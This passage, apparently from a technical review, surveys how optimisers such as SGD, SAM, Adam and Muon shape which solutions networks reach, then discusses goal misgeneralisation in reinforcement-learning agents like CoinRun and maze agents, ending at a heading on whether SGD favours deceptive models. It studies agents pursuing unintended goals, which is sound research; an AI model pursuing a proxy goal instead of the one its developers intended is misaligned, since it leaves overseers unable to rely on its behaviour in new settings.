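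The 56 models differ in several settings at once, so the test does not show whether a model would generalise better if gradient noise alone made it flatter. Damian and colleagues' label-noise experiment also does not show whether the flatness itself would improve generalisation.

### When the flattest solution is the right one

Whether the flattest solution generalises depends on the architecture and the target. In a linear model with squared error, the Hessian depends only on the inputs, so every perfect fit is equally flat, even though different fits can make different predictions on new inputs.

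Li, Wang and Arora proved that in a diagonal linear network, the preference for flat solutions lets label-noise SGD recover sparse targets. The same preference gives the wrong answer if the target is not sparse. In the earlier example with three training inputs, the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) are flatter than (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼). If the true weights are (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼), the flattest solution outputs 1 on the new input (1, 1, 1, 1), where the correct output is 0.

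Flatness can also favour an unreliable feature. Consider a model with output x₁y₁u₁ + x₂y₂u₂, trained on one example with features u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 1 and target 2. It can fit the example using either feature alone. The flattest parameters in each case give the following results.

| Feature used | Trace of H | Adaptive sum | Output when u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| u₂ | 4 | 8 | 0 |

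The solution that uses u₂ is flatter as measured by the trace, because u₂ has smaller values. But if u₁ represents an object's shape and u₂ a background colour that has changed in the new data, the sharper solution, which uses u₁, gives the correct answer. The adaptive sum is the same for both solutions, so it does not identify the reliable feature either. Curvature on the training data cannot show which feature will keep its relation to the target.

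### Sharpness-aware minimisation

An intervention can provide better evidence than a correlation. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, aims to reduce the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current parameters. At each step it

1. computes the gradient on a batch;
2. moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction of that gradient, which raises the loss;
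3. computes the gradient again at the new point;
4. returns to the original parameters and applies the second gradient there.

If L_B is the loss on the batch, the update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L_B(θₖ + ρ∇L_B(θₖ)/|∇L_B(θₖ)|)

SAM needs two gradients per step, so it roughly doubles the cost of training.

SAM often improves test accuracy, but this depends on using small batches to compute the uphill move. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, note that computing this move from the whole training set brings little or no benefit. Dividing each batch into smaller groups of m examples, with a separate uphill move for each, improves accuracy further as m decreases. These results are hard to explain if the benefit comes simply from lowering the worst-case loss over the full training set, which the full-batch version targets most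 directly.

Luo and colleagues explain the difference with an SDE. In a simpler version of SAM that does not divide by the length of the gradient, the drift follows the gradient of

L + (ρ/2)‖∇L‖² + (ρ/(2m)) tr Σ

When the uphill move uses the full training set, the last term disappears. Reducing m from 128 to 16 makes that term eight times stronger. Smith and colleagues derived the same two penalties for SGD, with coefficients of η/4 and about η/(4B). With m equal to the batch size B and ρ equal to η, this version of SAM would roughly triple both coefficients.

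Luo and colleagues call the noise penalty a form of sharpness regularisation because Σ approximately equals H near a minimum for log-likelihood losses. They tested this by starting SAM from a poor solution that SGD struggles to leave at a learning rate of 0.001. Smaller m reduced the gradient noise variance and raised test accuracy faster.

This experiment supports their account of SAM's dynamics but does not establish that flatness improves accuracy. SAM also reduced the noise variance, which is not equivalent to finding a flatter solution. When label noise differs between outputs, the solution with the least gradient noise can be much sharper than the flattest one. SAM also changes every step of training, so it may lead the network to learn different features before it gets near a minimum. To isolate the effect of flatness, an experiment would have to change flatness while keeping these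 other effects fixed.

SAM does not necessarily improve the trained model. In the language-model experiments in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), its pretraining loss was similar to or higher than AdamW's. SAM showed an advantage only after further changes to the models.

### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning moves a pretrained model's parameters by some vector Δ. If the pretraining gradient is small, the resulting rise in pretraining loss is approximately

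½ΔᵀHΔ

This rise measures forgetting, the loss of abilities acquired in pretraining. The rescaling objection is weaker here because Δ is a change in the actual parameters. For example, the points (1, 1) and (4, ¼) on the curve xy = 1 compute the same function, but adding independent noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each parameter raises the average loss by about 0.0001 at (1, 1), the flatter point, and 0.0008 at (4, ¼).

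Longer pretraining can make models less tolerant of fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about one billion parameters. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though the base model had improved between the two checkpoints. They found no such drop in OLMo-7B models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

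The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained separate models of 15 to 90 million parameters and reduced the learning rate to zero in every run. Gaussian noise of a fixed size did more damage the longer a model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Both tests measure sensitivity to parameter changes without relying on the Hessian.

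Watts and colleagues tested whether pretraining to flatter solutions reduces forgetting during fine-tuning. They trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with AdamW or SAM, then fine-tuned them on five datasets at many learning rates. They compared forgetting at the same fine-tuning loss, so a model could not appear more robust simply because it had learned less. For a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on program code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 if the model had been pretrained with AdamW and by 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM. SAM's advantage remained when they compared models with equal pretraining loss, so slower training under SAM is unlikely to explain it.

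Higher peak learning rates and shorter learning-rate decay also reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model worse. For the 60-million-parameter model, decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but decaying it over the last 5% gave the best results after fine-tuning. These changes alter both the step size and the effect of gradient noise, so they do not show that noise caused the improvement.

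Curvature measurements support part of the explanation. SAM and higher learning rates both lowered the curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the parameters. However, the approximation ½ΔᵀHΔ usually overestimated forgetting and became less accurate after longer pretraining and at higher fine-tuning learning rates, so it is only a rough upper limit in these experiments.

### Loss under quantisation

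Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, which changes its value by a rounding error. Watts and colleagues found that, in the 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 24 billion tokens, 4-bit quantisation raised the loss by 0.14 when the optimizer was AdamW and by 0.08 when it was SAM. With much longer pretraining, the increase was two to three times smaller with SAM than with AdamW.

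The relevant measure of sharpness depends on how the rounding works. If the errors are independent and similar in size for every parameter, the trace of H determines the average damage. If the errors are proportional to the parameters, the adaptive sum is more relevant. On xy = 1, proportional errors do equal damage at (1, 1) and (4, ¼), even though the trace is about eight times larger at the second point.

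Watts and colleagues also used SAM for the final 50 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's training, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. The resulting base model scored 42.9 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.2 after standard training. Yet SAM reduced the drop in score by 40% under 4-bit quantisation and by 31% after fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems. The reductions were 22% and 35% on two other fine-tuning datasets. Results for a fourth, MusicPile, are unclear because Watts and colleagues report greater robustness on all four datasets in one place and no improvement on MusicPile in another. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning or preference optimisation, so the benefit may not extend to models trained with those methods.

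## How the choice of optimiser changes behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Two training runs can reach the same loss and test accuracy while relying on different features of the input. The difference appears only on inputs where those features predict different outputs. Gradient noise can influence which features a model uses by moving the optimiser along the minimiser manifold, but the way an optimiser turns gradients into updates can also influence this, even when every gradient is exact.

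### Two cues and one training example

Suppose a model outputs w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are two cues and each weight is the square of a parameter, wⱼ = uⱼ². The only training input is (z₁, z₂) = (1, 2), with label 1. The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0) fit it using only the first cue, (0, ½) fit it using only the second, and every mixture with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fits it equally well. On the new input (1, 0), the output is w₁, so the first-cue solution predicts 1 and the second-cue solution predicts 0.

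With fresh label noise, SGD reduces the trace of the Hessian H. Here the trace is 4w₁ + 16w₂, which rises steadily from 4 at (1, 0) to 8 at (0, ½). SGD that starts near (0, ½) therefore drifts to (1, 0), unless u₁ starts at exactly zero, where its gradient is also zero and it stays there. Adam reduces tr(Diag(H)^½), which is 2u₁ + 4u₂ for positive parameters. This measure is 2 at (1, 0) and 2.83 at (0, ½), but 3.46 between them, at (⅓, ⅓). Both single-cue solutions are local minima of this measure, so with ε near zero Adam stays with whichever cue it started near.

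The route to the manifold matters as well. The table gives the result of training from u₁ = u₂ = 0.01 with small steps.

| Training | Weights reached | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, exact gradients | (0.007, 0.496) | 0.007 |
| Adam, exact gradients, ε = 0 | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 |
| SGD with label errors of ±½, η = 0.01, about 72,000 steps | (0.99, 0.005) | 0.99 |

Gradient descent increases u₂ faster because the second cue has the larger value, while Adam increases both parameters at the same speed. The update rule therefore changes the prediction even without noise. Label noise separately reverses which cue gradient descent favours. Under Adam, as on the unit circle, label noise would later favour whichever cue's parameter started larger.

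### Margins and the shape of the update

Most theory about which solution an optimiser selects without noise concerns linear classifiers trained with logistic loss on separable data, where some weights classify every training example correctly. The loss then approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so training selects a direction rather than a point. If each label yᵢ is +1 or −1, the margin of the weights w is the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) over the training examples, divided by the size of w. The direction with the largest margin therefore depends on how size is measured.

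Gradient descent maximises the ℓ₂ margin, which is normalised by the Euclidean length of w. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that full-batch Adam with ε = 0 maximises the ℓ∞ margin, which is normalised by the largest absolute weight. If the only training example is (1, 2) with label +1, gradient descent from zero selects the direction (1, 2) and Adam selects (1, 1). On the input (3, −2), where the second cue has changed sign, gradient descent's classifier gives a negative score and Adam's gives a positive one.

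Adam approaches the largest possible ℓ∞ margin because it takes nearly equal steps in every parameter. Let γ be that margin and S the sum of the learning rates so far. Once the loss L is small, a sign-like step of size η lowers it by about η‖∇L‖₁, and ‖∇L‖₁ is at least about γL. The loss therefore falls at least as fast as exp(−γS), which requires yᵢ(w·xᵢ) to grow to about γS for every example. No weight can have grown much beyond S, so the margin approaches γS/S = γ. The proof assumes that β₁ is no larger than β₂ and that the learning rate shrinks towards zero slowly enough for S to keep growing.

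AdamW's weight decay turns this preference into a limit on parameter size. A sign-like step adds at most η to a parameter's size, while decay removes η times the decay strength times that size. The two balance at 1/(decay strength), so with a strength of 0.1 no parameter can stay above 10 in size. Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW converges, it reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under such an ℓ∞ limit. In the two-cue regression, every perfect fit with moderate parameters lies inside a limit of 10, so the theorem does not determine which fit AdamW reaches. The theorem is more informative in classification, where the weights grow until they reach the limit.

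Muon sets the non-zero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to 1. The corresponding measure of the weights' size is the spectral norm, which is their largest singular value. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) studies margins under this norm for classification with several classes. If the only training input to a model with matrix weights is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, gradient descent selects diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while exact Muon selects equal diagonal weights. A weight matrix with a single row has only one singular value, so Muon's update has the same direction as gradient descent's.

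These preferences all arise from limits on how far one step can move the parameters. The limits apply to exact gradients too, so the preferences do not require gradient noise.

### Stabilising constants and small batches

A positive ε eventually removes Adam's ℓ∞ preference, because the gradients shrink with the loss and Adam behaves like gradient descent once √v is far below ε. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes in full-batch training. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to (ln 1/ε)², a quantity that equals about 340 for ε = 10⁻⁸. The classifier still has nearly the largest ℓ∞ margin then, and the number of steps needed to reach a given higher ℓ₂ margin grows as a power of 1/ε.

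The second stage is slow because the weights are already large. Their size at the transition is proportional to ln(1/ε), and they must move a similar distance to change direction noticeably, but the distance gradient descent moves them now grows only with the logarithm of the total step size. If the learning rate falls as 1/t, the second stage takes exponentially many steps, and most training would stop long before it ended. Fan and Szepesvári note that where training continues, this late change in direction can improve or worsen performance on new data, even after the model classifies every training example correctly.

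Practical Muon has a similar constant. It divides the gradient by its length plus 10⁻⁷, then applies a polynomial five times to approximate the singular-value step. When the gradient is tiny, the polynomial is nearly linear and the update is again proportional to the gradient. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that Muon with a fixed number of rounds and a positive constant therefore selects the same direction as gradient descent. Their guarantee requires very small steps, because five rounds of the standard polynomial multiply a tiny normalised gradient by about 485. For inputs of length 1 and logistic loss, the learning rate must be below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The result describes an eventual limit and is of little use for predicting how Muon behaves at ordinary learning rates.

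Removing the constant does not restore the spectral preference either. In the example with entries 2 and 1, Muon with one round of a simpler cubic polynomial selects weights in the ratio 1.57 to 1, which maximises neither margin. Wu and colleagues recover the spectral preference by letting the number of cubic rounds grow with the logarithm of training time.

Small batches also change which solution Adam prefers. With one example per step, Adam's v is a running average of squared single-example gradients. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) constructs data in which all features of an example have the same absolute value, such as (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, −2). On this data, dividing by √v rescales the updates to all parameters almost equally, so one-example Adam maximises the ℓ₂ margin, while full-batch Adam still maximises the ℓ∞ margin. On one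 such set of four examples, the ℓ₂ solution gives the first feature about 1.5 times the weight of the second, whereas every ℓ∞ solution weights them equally.

In the proof, Adam visits the examples in a fixed order, so the cause is gradient noise itself, not random order. In experiments, random sampling led to nearly the same direction. On ten random Gaussian points, Adam with a batch size of one ended closer to the ℓ₂ solution than full-batch Adam, but did not reach it. Baek and colleagues find that, for general data, the margin being maximised depends on the data.

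At every batch size, SGD maximises the ℓ₂ margin and Signum maximises the ℓ∞ margin. Signum takes the sign of a running average of gradients, so its result holds only if the average covers enough steps to approximate the full gradient.

### Shortcut features under SGD and Adam

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings. Many networks trained with SGD learn simple features first, and these may be shortcuts. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained with Adam rely on shortcuts less than those trained with SGD.

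The first experiment used points in a plane, where one class formed two clusters and the other formed one. A small network trained with full-batch gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used one coordinate. With full-batch Adam, it learned a bent boundary that used both and was closer to the best possible one, although test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher. With batches of 50, Adam's boundary was still more bent than SGD's but less so than in full-batch training. Because full-batch training has no minibatch noise, the comparison suggests that Adam's per-parameter scaling creates the difference and that noise reduces it. The results of Baek and colleagues also suggest this.

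Vasudeva and colleagues did not include full-batch runs in their image tests. In one test, a coloured patch accompanied each handwritten digit, red for one class and green for the other. They trained networks with SGD and Adam to the same loss, then swapped the colours. Accuracy was 66.6% for SGD and 86% for Adam. In another test, each image combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit agreed with it in 95% of cases. They grouped the images by label and digit, and measured accuracy in the worst group. Over five seeds, it averaged 0.8% for SGD and 14.2% for Adam, so both networks usually followed the digit when it conflicted with the photograph. When they retrained only the last layer on balanced data, the figures rose to 71% and 85%. The hidden layers of the network trained with Adam therefore held more usable information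 about the photograph, even though its predictions had mostly followed the digit.

They also fine-tuned pretrained networks on four standard datasets, with these average results over four runs.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Average accuracy, SGD | Average accuracy, Adam | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 85.7% | 86.3% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | gender, when predicting hair colour | 93.7% | 94.1% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
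| MultiNLI | negation words | 80.2% | 81.8% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments | mentions of demographic groups | 73.0% | 83.7% | 43.7% | 69.6% |

The MultiNLI results are the best evidence that the optimiser matters even when average accuracy is similar, because Adam and SGD differ by 1.6 points in average accuracy but by 12.8 points in worst-group accuracy. On the two image datasets, the differences between optimisers are smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, SGD was much worse in average accuracy as well as worst-group accuracy, so it may simply have trained poorly. Vasudeva and colleagues tried several learning rates for Adam on these datasets but only one per dataset for SGD, which makes the comparison uneven.

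Initialisation can matter as much as the optimiser. One experiment used artificial data with a complex reliable feature and a simple shortcut, and measured how well a retrained last layer could recover the reliable feature. With standard initial weights, the correlation was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam. Making the initial weights ten times smaller closed most of this gap, raising the correlation for SGD to 0.79 and leaving it at 0.87 for Adam.

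### When SGD relies on the shortcut less

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found cases in which SGD does better than Muon. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that identified the digit, and trained a small convolutional network with each optimiser at its best learning rate. When the pixel and the digit conflicted, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Adam also relied on the pixel more than SGD did.

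SGD reached higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel when the pixel had been faint in training, but Muon did better when it had been bright. In a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, the time gradient descent takes to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to the pattern's strength, whereas a simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same speed and so finishes the weaker ones first. SGD therefore takes longer than Muon to learn a weak shortcut, but learns a strong one before anything else. This reconciles the pixel experiment with the results of Vasudeva and colleagues, who used shortcuts that were easy to learn.

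Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers could choose an optimiser to get solutions with desired properties, much as they choose an architecture. But in the pixel experiment, the optimiser that favours the intended feature at one brightness favours the shortcut at another, so a researcher would need to know how strong the unwanted feature is.

The linear theory behind the experiment assumes exact gradients, but all the runs used batches of 64, so the experiment does not test the role of noise. Muon's runs also used weight decay, which may account for part of the difference between the optimisers. Simple classifiers trained on the networks' last hidden layer could recover both the digit and the pixel under either optimiser, so the networks had learned both features, and the choice of optimiser changed how much weight they gave to each.

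### Unseen combinations

Dragutinović and colleagues also tested whether a model would discover a rule shared by several tasks. In one test, a linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all sharing one hidden layer. The same rule applied to all 49 combinations, but training covered only 14. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD gave correct outputs for the other 35. Its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the number needed for the shared rule, while the network trained with simplified Muon had a hidden layer with a much higher effective rank.

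The proposed explanation is again how fast each pattern grows. Under gradient descent, a hidden pattern used for many combinations receives a larger gradient and grows faster than one used for a single combination. Muon removes this advantage, so separate memorised solutions can grow as fast as the shared one.

The choice of optimiser also affected a two-layer transformer trained to count around a circle of eight numbers. The training sequences included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test sequences used steps of −2. The model trained with SGD predicted steps of −2 almost as well as steps of 2, but models trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW did not. SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation, or added fully connected layers. Ordinary language models have all three, so this experiment gives little reason to expect SGD to generalise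 better in them.

### Corrupted inputs and new tasks

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, reached a more favourable conclusion about Muon with larger models. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet and GPT-2 language models of 124 and 354 million parameters, using three seeds and separately tuned learning rates. Muon had the best average results on images with added noise, blur and similar damage, and on text with typing errors, although SGD did slightly better on two of four kinds of image damage with a ResNet-18. Models trained with Muon also did at least as well as the others after adaptation to new tasks.

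Averaged over layers, the hidden states of the small vision transformer had an effective rank of 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. Ruan and colleagues interpret a high effective rank as a sign of richer features. But in the 49-combination task, the higher rank accompanied memorisation. A wider range of features helps if a new task needs a feature that the old task made little use of, but it can hurt if the new task depends on recognising that several old tasks follow one rule.

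The experiments matched optimisers by amount of training rather than by accuracy on undamaged data, so some of Muon's advantage may come from better training overall. The theoretical analysis compares optimisers at equal loss in a one-layer model with exact gradients, where Muon's average margin is larger than Adam's. Gradient noise could reduce such differences in practice, since Jacobs and Burkholz found that smaller batches lowered the effective rank of models trained with Muon.

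### Differences between random seeds

Repeated runs with the same optimiser can differ much more in accuracy on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones. In the CelebA experiment, SGD's average accuracy varied by about ±0.3 percentage points over four runs and its worst-group accuracy by ±3.1. For Adam on MultiNLI, the figures were ±0.2 and ±1.9. Part of this difference is expected, because the worst group contains fewer examples, so each changed prediction has a larger effect on its accuracy.

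The evidence from the artificial data does not depend on a small test group. With the smaller initial weights, SGD's test accuracy over five seeds was 96.1% ± 1.4. The correlation measuring how well a retrained last layer recovers the shortcut was 0.77 ± 0.20, so networks with similar accuracy had learned the shortcut to quite different degrees. Adam's results varied less, with an accuracy of 97.8% ± 0.8 and a correlation of 0.42 ± 0.08.

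A new seed usually changes both the initial weights and the batch order, and these experiments do not separate the two. Repeating runs from the same initial weights with different batch orders would isolate the part of gradient noise's effect that varies randomly between runs. It would not reveal drift that noise causes in the same direction in every run, as in the two-cue example, where label noise leads SGD to the first cue whatever the order of the errors. Detecting that drift requires a comparison with full-batch training from the same initial weights.

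## Which learned objectives generalise unexpectedly

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its parameters so that rewarded actions become more likely. If two goals lead to the same actions in training, the rewards don't determine which one the agent learns, just as one training example could not determine the weights of the two cues. The agent may then skilfully pursue the wrong goal in a new setting. Gradient noise could in principle affect which goal it learns, but the argument for this has several weak steps.

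### Goal misgeneralisation and faulty rewards

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralisation as what happens when an agent trained on a reward R earns little of R in a changed environment but still acts capably, as if it were optimising a different reward R′.

One test of whether an agent is acting capably compares two probabilities of the path it took. The first is averaged over agents with different goals, and the second over fixed rules that turn observations into actions. If the first is higher, the behaviour counts as goal-directed. In a small gridworld, paths to the goal's old position had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the fixed-rule explanation, so the goal explanation was far better. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the values were 72 and 69, which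 indicates a failure of capability.

An agent can learn the wrong objective even when the reward is correct. If it is rewarded for collecting coins but every training coin is on the right, it may learn to move right instead, and it then scores badly once the coins move. With a faulty reward, such as one for moving right when the designer wants coins collected, the agent can ignore the coins and still score highly.

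In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the definition of goal misgeneralisation beyond reinforcement learning and require that the model could pursue the intended goal in the new setting. In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the negative rewards it was collecting. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

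### The coin experiments

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right end. When they moved the coin to random positions, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

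Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. Even when trained without such levels, the agent missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

The agent consisted of an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic assigned high values to positions at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The actor walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it, although the critic assigned the highest value to the position just before it. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, even though they shared most of a network and learned from the same experience.

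### Whether the maze agent has one goal

In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a larger region during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this preference for colour but found that changing only the random seed could switch it to shape. The paper traced the preference to which colour channel the agent used to detect the object, which was arbitrary. About one agent in 500 solved the task in an unusual way. The seed can also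 change the sampled actions, so this result does not isolate the effect of gradient noise either.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) questioned whether such an agent has a single goal. They studied one of the networks from Langosco and colleagues, trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5 × 5 region at the upper right. In about 5,000 new mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it went to the cheese in some and the corner in others. Three distances, including the distance from the decision point to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese.

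Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on context. They also found 11 internal channels that track the cheese's location. Replacing these channels' values with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision point in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

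In some mazes the agent learned to go to the corner, even though this does not maximise reward when the cheese may be in any of 25 squares. This is a problem for any theory in which training first finds all the goals that maximise reward and the optimiser then picks one. However, the three distances improve prediction by only 11 percentage points, so much of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained.

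### From optimiser bias to a learned goal

The argument that the optimiser influences the learned goal has three premises:

1. Several goals fit the training data.
2. The optimiser prefers some of the parameter settings that fit the data.
3. The preferred settings implement one goal rather than another.

There is good evidence that several goals can fit the same training levels, and they need not fit equally well. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider returns between 0 and 1 and a proxy that conflicts with the intended goal in a fraction α of training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in intended return in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best average return, it can stop at this one whenever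 α is no larger than ε. With α = 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average in training. If the goals conflict in 90% of later levels and the agent loses more than 0.5 in each of those, its average loss rises above 0.45.

The theorem shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not that an optimiser tends to produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training against an adversary prevents goal misgeneralisation in the ideal case. The adversary selects the levels where the agent falls furthest short of optimal performance. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust but still sometimes failed. These methods change the training data rather than the optimiser's noise.

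Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a theory of which policy comes first. They extend singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, replacing the loss with the regret G, the shortfall from the best possible return. The switch from a simpler policy, with a smaller learning coefficient λ, to a better one comes when the number of episodes n reaches

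n / ln n = (difference in λ) / (difference in G)

If the values of λ differ by 20 and the regrets by 0.01, the switch comes at about 20,000 episodes. If levels that separate the goals are rarer, so that the regrets differ by only 0.001, the switch comes at about 250,000 episodes.

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a grid where the cheese was often, but not always, in the top-left corner. Agents first moved up and left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change of behaviour, regret fell and the estimate of λ rose, as predicted. They leave open exactly how the theory relates to SGD.

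The inference from parameter settings to goals is weaker, because rescaling a network's parameters can change its sharpness without changing its policy. In the grid experiment, the estimate of λ fell gradually during the final phase of every run, although the policy hardly changed. An optimiser can therefore move a long way towards the settings it tends to reach without affecting the learned goal.

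Flatness or volume could still affect which goal a network learns if the parameter settings for one goal were typically flatter or more numerous than those for another. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, applies the volume argument to goals and conjectures that simple ones occupy more of parameter space. It reports no experiments and notes that parameters encode policies, not goals, and a simple goal can have complicated policies. One commenter suggested that the order in which an agent learns behaviours may matter more than the volume of the final solutions.

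### Noise from the agent's own actions

The slow SDE describes how noise moves an optimiser along the minimisers of a fixed loss. Reinforcement learning has another source of noise, because the agent samples its actions and learns only from those it takes.

Suppose an agent takes route A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and route B otherwise, and both routes earn a reward of 1. REINFORCE, the simple method that Elliott and colleagues used, updates θ by the learning rate η times the reward times the gradient of the log probability of the chosen action. This changes θ by η(1 − p) after A and by −ηp after B. The average change is zero and its variance is η²p(1 − p), so θ moves at random even though every value of θ earns the same reward.

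This variance is 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = ½. The agent therefore eventually spends most of its time near policies that almost always take the same route, and which route that is depends on chance. If only route A leads to the intended goal in a new setting, whether the agent pursues that goal also depends on chance. Larger batches would reduce the noise, but averaging over every recorded episode would not remove it, because the agent's random choices determined what was recorded.

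The effect depends on the algorithm. In this example, subtracting the average reward of 1 from each reward makes every update zero, so the noise disappears. Methods with a critic, including the one Langosco and colleagues used, approximate this subtraction.

Whether the loss is fixed also depends on the method. If every episode starts afresh, the expected return is a fixed function of the parameters, so a theory like the slow SDE might still apply to REINFORCE. But Langosco and colleagues used an algorithm whose loss keeps changing during training. It builds a loss from each batch of experience, makes three passes over that batch, then collects new experience with the changed policy.

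Without resets, the agent's actions also change the environment. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop trees that grow back faster when more are standing. While the agent was unskilled, its training data were consistent with both chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. As it improved, it cut down nearly all the trees in most copies of the environment and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. Theories of drift along a fixed set of minimisers do not cover this case.

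### Drift towards low gradient noise

John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), in *SGD's Bias*, argued that SGD tends to move from regions with high gradient noise to regions with low noise. He started from the conventional SDE and asked how the probability density of θ changes over time. For batches of B examples, the density moves as if there were an extra drift of

−(η/(2B)) ∇·Σ

where the i-th entry of ∇·Σ is the sum of ∂Σᵢⱼ/∂θⱼ over all j. His physical example is a grain of pollen in water. The grain moves quickly through warm water and slowly through cold water, so it spends more time where the water is cold.

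Steven Byrnes replied that variation in how fast particles spread is not enough to make them gather where they spread slowly. Air moves slowly through the gaps in a pile of rocks, but at constant temperature it is no denser there than in the open room. He suggested that the outcome might depend on whether the noise is evaluated at the start or the end of each random step.

Wentworth answered with a random walk whose rate of leaving each state depends on that state. If the walk leaves state 1 at rate 2 and state 2 at rate 1, it spends twice as long in state 2 as in state 1. Air molecules enter and leave the rock pile at equal rates, so this asymmetry does not arise there. Byrnes accepted the explanation. The random walk model applies to SGD because SGD computes each gradient before taking the step.

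Wentworth also accepted that the average position need not move. In the route example, the average change in θ is zero, but the agent spends most of its time where the noise is low. The example also shows why a bias towards low noise may not determine a goal. The noise is equally low whether the agent always takes one route or always takes the other, so the bias favours a consistent choice but not a particular route.

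The extra term omits the slow SDE's drift towards lower curvature when Σ is constant, so it does not fully account for selection by noise. Wentworth said he had little theory or evidence about what low-noise regions contain, but he suspected that they favour networks whose modular structure matches the environment's.

### Whether SGD favours deceptive models

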